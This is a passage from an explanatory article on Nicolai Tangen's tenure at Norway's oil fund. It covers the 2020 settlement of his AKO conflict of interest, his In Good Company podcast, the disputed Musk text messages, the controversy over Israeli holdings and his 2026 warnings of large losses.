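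Norges Bank looked at how willing countries and territories were to share information with tax authorities. A forum hosted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rates them on this. The forum gave Jersey the same rating as Norway, and the Cayman Islands the same rating as Denmark and Germany. Jersey, the Cayman Islands and Ireland had also joined a system that automatically sends Norway information every year.

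Tax Justice Network Norway, which campaigns against tax havens, focused instead on financial secrecy. A country can answer every proper request from a foreign tax office and still hide company owners from everyone else. Norway's access is also limited, because beyond the yearly reports it can obtain information only if it is "foreseeably relevant" to a tax matter. The OECD rules out "fishing expeditions", so officials must already have some idea of what they are looking for.

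Norges Bank encountered this secrecy when the Council wanted to know who else had invested in AKO's funds. AKO was not free to disclose the names, and the bank never got the list. Fund managers elsewhere also keep their clients' names confidential, so this is weak evidence against the Cayman Islands in particular. But without the list, the bank could not rule out that its chief executive had invested alongside people it would not want to be associated with.

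Olsen's strongest point was that Tangen's income came from AKO Capital, a British company, and that he had always paid British tax on it. This was in line with NBIM's expectation that companies pay tax where they create value. The Council's June report had wrongly described AKO Capital as registered in the Cayman Islands and Ireland, when only its funds were. Olsen also said that the bank had found nothing in Tangen's affairs that went against NBIM's principles, but the bank never disclosed what it had checked. Brodtkorb worried that NBIM would find it hard to press companies for openness if its own chief executive had money in places known for secrecy, though she did not accuse Tangen of breaking the principles.

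### Whether a stock picker suited the job

Olsen told the committee that nobody had contested Tangen's qualifications. But in BI Business Review that month, Espen Henriksen and Martin Schmalz questioned whether a stock picker suits a fund that follows an index.

The doubt is fair, because NBIM has little room to depart from its benchmark index. Olsen partly prompted it by citing Tangen's "impressive results" in investment management. Tangen achieved those results by choosing a small number of shares with few restrictions, so they are poor evidence that he could run a fund that owns a little of almost everything.

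In the job description, the board sought knowledge of financial markets, but also proven leadership, experience of building a strong performance culture and skill in handling reputation and crises. Tangen had founded and led a successful firm, which counts in his favour on leadership, although the firm was small. The board could have argued more convincingly that NBIM needed a manager who understood investing, and that Tangen's record as a stock picker mattered less.

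In a parliamentary motion, members warned that a chief executive as closely connected to London as Tangen might gradually move more of the fund's work out of Norway (Stortinget, 2020).

### The settlement of August 2020

On 21 August, the finance committee set out three conclusions, which Norges Bank quoted in its reply, *Appointment and assumption of office of NBIM CEO* (2020). The head of NBIM could not have holdings that might "create or appear to create conflicts of interest" that could weaken trust in the bank, or holdings that might weaken the fund's work on tax and transparency. The bank had to settle both matters before he took office.

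The committee did not order Tangen to sell anything. But it had decided to judge by appearances, and using lawyers and outside managers could not easily satisfy that test while he still owned the stake. The committee also cited advice from the Ministry of Justice that the government could presumably issue general instructions to the bank, even if they affected this appointment. The finance minister, Jan Tore Sanner, met Olsen the same day. Tangen had ruled out giving up his stake, according to SWFI's *Norway Finance Minister Meets with Norges Bank Governor* (2020).

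On 24 August Tangen agreed to give up his holding in AKO Capital and his fund investments. The holding and his right to its dividends would go irrevocably to the AKO Foundation by 1 January 2021, once the British authorities had approved the transfer. Until then Keiserud would keep control of the votes. Gabler would sell the fund investments instead of managing them, with the sale expected on 1 October, and the proceeds would go into bank deposits. Almost any other share or fund would have overlapped with the oil fund's holdings.

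The change cost him no dividends while he ran NBIM, because he had already promised those to charity. But he gave up the income he would have received after leaving, as well as his share of the proceeds from any future sale of the firm. A 46 percent share of AKO's profit for the year to February 2020 would have been nearly £150 million.

Tangen agreed to donate only his stake in AKO Capital to charity. He kept the money from his fund investments; on 1 April he had personally held about $400 million in AKO's funds. Some press accounts say incorrectly that he gave away his whole fortune.

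Tangen signed the revised contract in August and took office on 1 September as planned, as Norges Bank later recorded. Under the timetable, he could start before selling the funds or transferring the stake.

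## The In Good Company podcast and his record as chief executive

About a year and a half into the job, Tangen began interviewing the heads of companies the oil fund owns shares in. His podcast, *In Good Company*, opened on 22 March 2022 with *Bernard Looney CEO of BP* (2022). David Solomon of Goldman Sachs and Mary Barra of General Motors came next. Of the 20 episodes that NBIM's *In Good Company* lists for that year, 18 were with executives or chairmen of large companies. One was with Albert Baehny, chairman of Geberit, the cistern maker that AKO's book used as an example of quality. Baehny was the first person Tangen called for advice when he became head of NBIM.

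NBIM presents the podcast as part of being open about its investments. It is meant to teach listeners about the companies, the people who run them and how they deal with a large shareholder. The later guests fit that purpose less well. Of the ten guests between early October and early December 2026, only four ran companies outside the investment business. The others included the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, the business professor Scott Galloway and John Armitage, Tangen's former boss at Egerton Capital.

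### Format and audience

A new interview comes out every Wednesday and usually lasts 30 to 55 minutes. As of November 2026, a shorter episode follows on Friday, in which Tangen and Marthe Skaar, NBIM's chief of communications, go over the week's interview. NBIM makes the podcast with producers from PLAN-B, and its own staff research the guests, sometimes with help from the portfolio managers who invest in the guest's company.

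Tangen starts by telling listeners how large a stake the fund has in the guest's company, according to Fortune (2024). Most of his questions are friendly, but some are less comfortable. He asked Solomon whether being a DJ had made him a better leader, and soon after, whether one person should be both chief executive and chairman of the bank, a question shareholders vote on. He asked Michael O'Leary of Ryanair whether very cheap flights were good for the environment.

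Tangen had recorded about 70 interviews by August 2024. The podcast, *In Good Company with Nicolai Tangen*, reached episode 307 in early December 2026. Considerably fewer of these are interviews, because the count includes the Friday discussions, which made up three of the last seven episodes. NBIM has also released ten-minute highlights as separate episodes.

By April 2024 people had downloaded the podcast about 3 million times, or more than 40,000 times per episode. Fortune still described it as far from well known.

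### What Tangen says it achieves

Tangen told the Wall Street Journal that NBIM wanted to be the most transparent fund in the world and that, as a big owner, "we actually have access to these CEOs". He also believes the podcast has greatly raised the fund's profile, especially in the United States. Walt reported in August 2024, in *Nicolai Tangen runs Norway’s $1.7 trillion investment fund*, that Tangen's evidence was the about 1,500 résumés NBIM received for three summer internships in New York.

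That is 500 applicants for each place. The podcast may well have helped, but the figure is weak evidence of that, because finance internships in New York attract plenty of applicants anyway and many finance students would have heard of a $1.7 trillion fund without the podcast. A comparison with the number of applicants before 2022 would be useful, and so would a survey asking the 1,500 how they had heard of NBIM.

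### The Elon Musk messages

In April 2024 Tangen interviewed Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla. The oil fund owns about 1 percent of Tesla. On 23 April, at NBIM's annual investment conference, Tangen told the audience that Musk had said he would come the following year.

The next day two reporters at the business newspaper E24 asked NBIM for the correspondence. In *Musk-meldingene*, Bøe and Solheimsnes (2026) recount that the first texts they received showed Tangen inviting Musk to "the coolest dinner in Europe". NBIM had blacked out the location in a related email, but so poorly that the reporters could copy the hidden text, which showed that the dinner was to be at Tangen's home. NBIM later said it had changed the plan to a restaurant or another suitable venue.

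On 8 June NBIM announced that it would vote against a pay award to Musk worth about $56 billion, which it had also opposed in 2018. It objected to the award's size and structure, and to dilution, because issuing new shares to Musk would leave every other shareholder with a smaller part of Tesla. It also cited "lack of mitigation of key person risk", the danger of a company depending too heavily on one individual. Tesla's shareholders approved the award anyway.

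Musk turned down the invitation on 14 October. In texts quoted by Confino (2025) in *Elon Musk gave the cold shoulder to Norway's $1.4 trillion sovereign wealth*, he wrote that attending would be "very difficult and expensive". He added that he rarely asked for favours and that Tangen, having declined one, should not ask for one in return until he had made amends. "Friends are as friends do," he wrote. Tangen replied that he fully understood and that "as a large shareholder we cheer for you".

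NBIM gave E24 the part of the messages about the trip being difficult and expensive and blacked out the rest, citing an exemption for documents about managing investments. The Ministry of Finance, which heard E24's appeal, rejected that argument but still refused to release the messages because it considered them too private to count as official documents. E24 then complained to the Parliamentary Ombud, who handles complaints against public bodies. The ombud asked to see the messages on 24 January 2025, and E24 reported on the secrecy three days later. E24 also found minutes in which the Supervisory Council warned Olsen's successor as governor, Ida Wolden Bache, that Tangen's texts with Musk could harm the bank's reputation. NBIM released the messages on 28 January, citing the increased interest in the case.

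At a press conference soon afterwards, Tangen said that NBIM had released every message about the pay award and, according to IPE, that he and Musk had never talked about it. But the full exchange, which NBIM sent to E24 in February, included further texts about the award. In two of them Tangen explained to Musk why NBIM planned to vote no, and in one he told him not to take it personally. His claim that they had never talked about it can therefore be true only of spoken conversation. NBIM's communications department took the blame for the incorrect statement about the releases, saying it had not told him clearly enough which messages the press already had.

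NBIM also said it had not released these texts earlier because nobody had asked for them. But another newspaper, Dagens Næringsliv, had asked for communication about the pay award and been refused. In January 2026 two of Musk's messages were still secret. NBIM argued that publishing such exchanges in detail could damage companies' trust in it as an investor.

### Whether friendly interviews affect the fund's role as owner

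NBIM's votes show no sign that the interview made it more lenient toward Musk. It opposed his pay two months after the podcast, and in November 2025 it opposed a new award potentially worth $1 trillion. Bloomberg's *Tesla's $1 Trillion Musk Award Opposed by Norway Wealth Fund* (2025) described that vote as the strongest opposition yet from a major shareholder. NBIM supported both directors up for election in 2024, including Musk's brother, but in 2025 it voted against two of the three candidates and against a proposal for Tesla to invest in xAI, Musk's AI company.

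Still, this was a fairly easy test. NBIM had opposed the 2018 award from the start, so changing sides after a friendly interview would have been embarrassing. Tangen also said a separate department handled pay votes and he was not involved. If the interviews do make NBIM gentler with companies, the effect is more likely to occur in private meetings, which outsiders can't observe.

Musk treated an ordinary shareholder vote as a favour that a friend had refused. Tangen said they knew each other only from a 30-minute podcast, but he had also invited Musk to dinner at his home, and his texts were warm and informal. A chief executive treated that way can more easily take a no vote personally. Tangen accepted part of this criticism and said he needed to be "a bit more formal". But Musk might have been angry anyway. The day after NBIM announced its vote, he complained publicly that it was "not OK".

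Better access to companies could help NBIM as an owner, but the podcast adds little. Tangen estimates that his staff already hold about 3,000 meetings a year with company executives, and a weekly podcast adds about 50 conversations, less than 2 percent of that number. The main benefit must therefore be that the public can listen. An interviewer who needs a new guest every week also has a reason not to offend future guests. Since NBIM publishes its votes, researchers could check whether it supports management more often at companies whose leaders have been guests than at similar companies. That would be better evidence than one quarrel with an unusually combative chief executive.

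### Personal prominence and openness

Musk wrote in another text exchange that Tangen was using the fund "to promote himself". Musk had an obvious grievance, but critics in Norway have made a similar complaint.

Eivind Trædal, a Green Party politician, objected in November to an interview Tangen had given the New Yorker (*Hva mener Nicolai Tangen egentlig om klimaendringer?*, 2026). He wrote that Tangen had described himself in it as the most powerful person readers had never heard of. When the interviewer asked whether he believed in man-made climate change, Tangen had brought up the Little Ice Age, a regional cold period that climate sceptics often cite. Trædal did not think Tangen was a climate denier, but said the correct answer was simply "yes".

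Trædal contrasted Tangen with Slyngstad, who kept a low profile. The fund does not depend on its chief executive choosing shares or making deals, so in Trædal's view Norway gains little from Tangen's fame and could lose a lot from a foolish remark. Sony Kapoor, the think tank head who doubted in 2020 that the job made much difference to returns, told Walt that every Norwegian knows Tangen's name. He said hardly anyone could name the head of the asset management department at the Ministry of Finance, whom he called "probably 20 times more powerful". If Kapoor is right, the publicity may mislead Norwegians about who decides how their money is invested.

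NBIM argues that openness builds trust in the fund and knowledge about it, in Norway and abroad. That is a good reason for a state fund to explain itself, since the whole population owns it and most people will never read an annual report. A podcast with a lively host probably reaches people who would not read a white paper.

But NBIM decides what goes into the podcast. It did not want to publish the Musk messages, which it withheld for three months and released only after the ombud and the press had become involved. Tangen called the freedom of information law "a cornerstone of Norwegian democracy" but added that too little privacy could harm the fund's relationships with companies. That concern has some merit, but the Ministry had already rejected the investment exemption for the October messages, which contained little besides Musk's annoyance and Tangen's polite reply.

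### AI in his work

AI comes up often in Tangen's interviews. His guests have included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD and, in October 2026, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In the Friday episode after the Schmidt interview, Tangen explained why he thinks over-regulating AI could hold Europe back and companies must change their culture much faster. He and Skaar also discussed a gap between men and women in how much NBIM's staff use AI, though the episode's description gives no figures. Tangen has an interest in how AI is regulated, because the fund's largest holding in the middle of 2026 was the AI chip company Nvidia, at 612 billion kroner, according to NBIM.

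### Results and a second term

In November 2024, Tangen told his staff, "I don't feel that the job is finished," according to Bloomberg's *Norway Wealth Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Plans to Seek New Term* (2024). The Musk messages were released two months later. In his leadership book, published in Norway in August 2025 and since translated as *Tell Me I'm Wrong*, he admits that he felt terrible during the affair and feared the bank would not renew his contract. Norges Bank's *Nicolai Tangen reappointed as CEO of NBIM for a second five-year term* (2025) announced the renewal on 18 March, seven weeks after the messages were released. Bache credited him with "solid results". His new term began on 1 September 2025.

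The fund's value doubled in the four years to August 2026, according to Bilanz's *Rekordrendite 2026* (2026). Most of that increase has little to do with Tangen, and the first half of 2026 shows how strongly the market affects the fund. It lost 1.9 percent, or about 400 billion kroner, in the first quarter but ended the half-year with a record gain of 1.4 trillion, so it must have earned about 1.8 trillion in the second quarter. NBIM's return relative to the index is a fairer measure of its work. In October 2026 Daniel Balthasar, who helps lead NBIM's active strategies, discussed on the podcast what he called a tougher year for active management.

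Tangen has had more influence on how NBIM uses its votes. Since 2021 NBIM has published its voting intentions five days before each company meeting, with a short reason whenever it opposes the board. Espen Henriksen, one of the academics who doubted in 2020 that a stock picker suited the job, told Walt that NBIM had helped rally other shareholders to its causes. NBIM says in its notices that publication "is not intended to influence the vote of other shareholders". The wording may be a legal precaution, since regulators can treat investors who act together as a single investor. Early publication still gives other investors time to consider NBIM's reasons.

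### The dispute over Israeli holdings

In August 2025 Norwegian media reported that the fund owned shares in Israeli companies that serviced fighter jets, supplied cameras for drones used in Gaza or owned property in the occupied West Bank. NewsInEnglish.no's *Summertime blues for Oil Fund boss* describes how the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, demanded a full review by 20 August. The Greens called for Tangen to resign but found little support. Along with the Socialist Left and the Reds, they wanted the fund to sell all its Israeli investments, while the newspaper Aftenposten argued for selling only those linked to violations.

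Tangen shared responsibility with a separate Council on Ethics, which assesses companies and recommends which ones to exclude. Its leader, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, admitted that "we aren't rigged for such extreme situations as Gaza". In October 2026 an expert committee proposed that the council should continue to assess companies but stop recommending what to do about them, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Norges Bank would decide whether to exclude a company or try to change it, and would normally try to change it first. If the government adopts this, the bank and NBIM will find it harder to blame the council in the next dispute.

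That summer Tangen also had to repay about 230,000 kroner in travel expenses. He had combined work trips with personal travel and said he had misunderstood the rule that employees must pay any extra cost themselves. He apologised and took full responsibility.

### The warnings of August 2026

On 11 August 2026, the day before NBIM presented its half-year results, Tangen told an audience at Arendalsuka, Norway's annual political festival, to prepare for the fund to lose much or even all of its value. He pointed out that shares fell by 80 percent in the crash that began in 1929, and argued that no country had ever kept such a large fortune over time, according to Digi.no's *Tangen*.

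Tangen told the newspaper VG that "the oil fund can disappear," Hartung (2026) reported in *Chok i Norge*. He thought a long depression could cost the fund more than 12,000 billion kroner and roughly halve what the government can spend from it each year. NBIM had earlier estimated the possible losses from a collapse in AI shares and from geopolitical conflict. The table applies all three scenarios to a fund of 22,000 billion kroner and uses the Ministry's 3 percent guideline for spending.

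| Scenario | Fall in value | Loss in kroner | Yearly spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | none | none | 660 billion |
| AI bubble bursts | 35 percent | 7,700 billion | 429 billion |
| Geopolitical conflict, worst case | 37 percent | 8,100 billion | 416 billion |
| Tangen's long depression | 55 percent | 12,000 billion | 300 billion |

Complete loss is much less likely. Tangen gave nuclear war and a biological terror attack as examples, and he called the attack possible but not very likely.

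The risk from AI is more immediate, because so many of the fund's largest holdings depend on it. Tangen said the ten largest made up almost 25 percent of the fund's value, but he was probably thinking of its shares alone. In the holdings NBIM published for the middle of 2026, the ten largest came to about 3,430 billion kroner, roughly 15 percent of the whole fund and just over a fifth of its shares. All ten are technology companies, and he warned that one thing could now damage many of them at once.

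Tangen can't do much about this, since the Ministry chose the index. He has more freedom with unlisted renewable energy infrastructure, where the fund had only 114 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, a quarter of what its mandate allows, according to *Oljefondets «far» vil investere mindre i USA og mer i klima* (Tveitdal, 2026). Knut Kjær, the fund's first head, wants it to own less in the United States and invest more in climate projects in poorer countries, which he thinks would make it less vulnerable.

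Tangen calls the warnings "expectation management". They are also the best answer to Trædal's claim that Norway gains little from Tangen's fame. After a crash, the fund's rules would require NBIM to buy more shares, just when many voters might want it to sell. A chief executive whom most Norwegians recognise, and who had warned them beforehand, would have a better chance of persuading them to wait.
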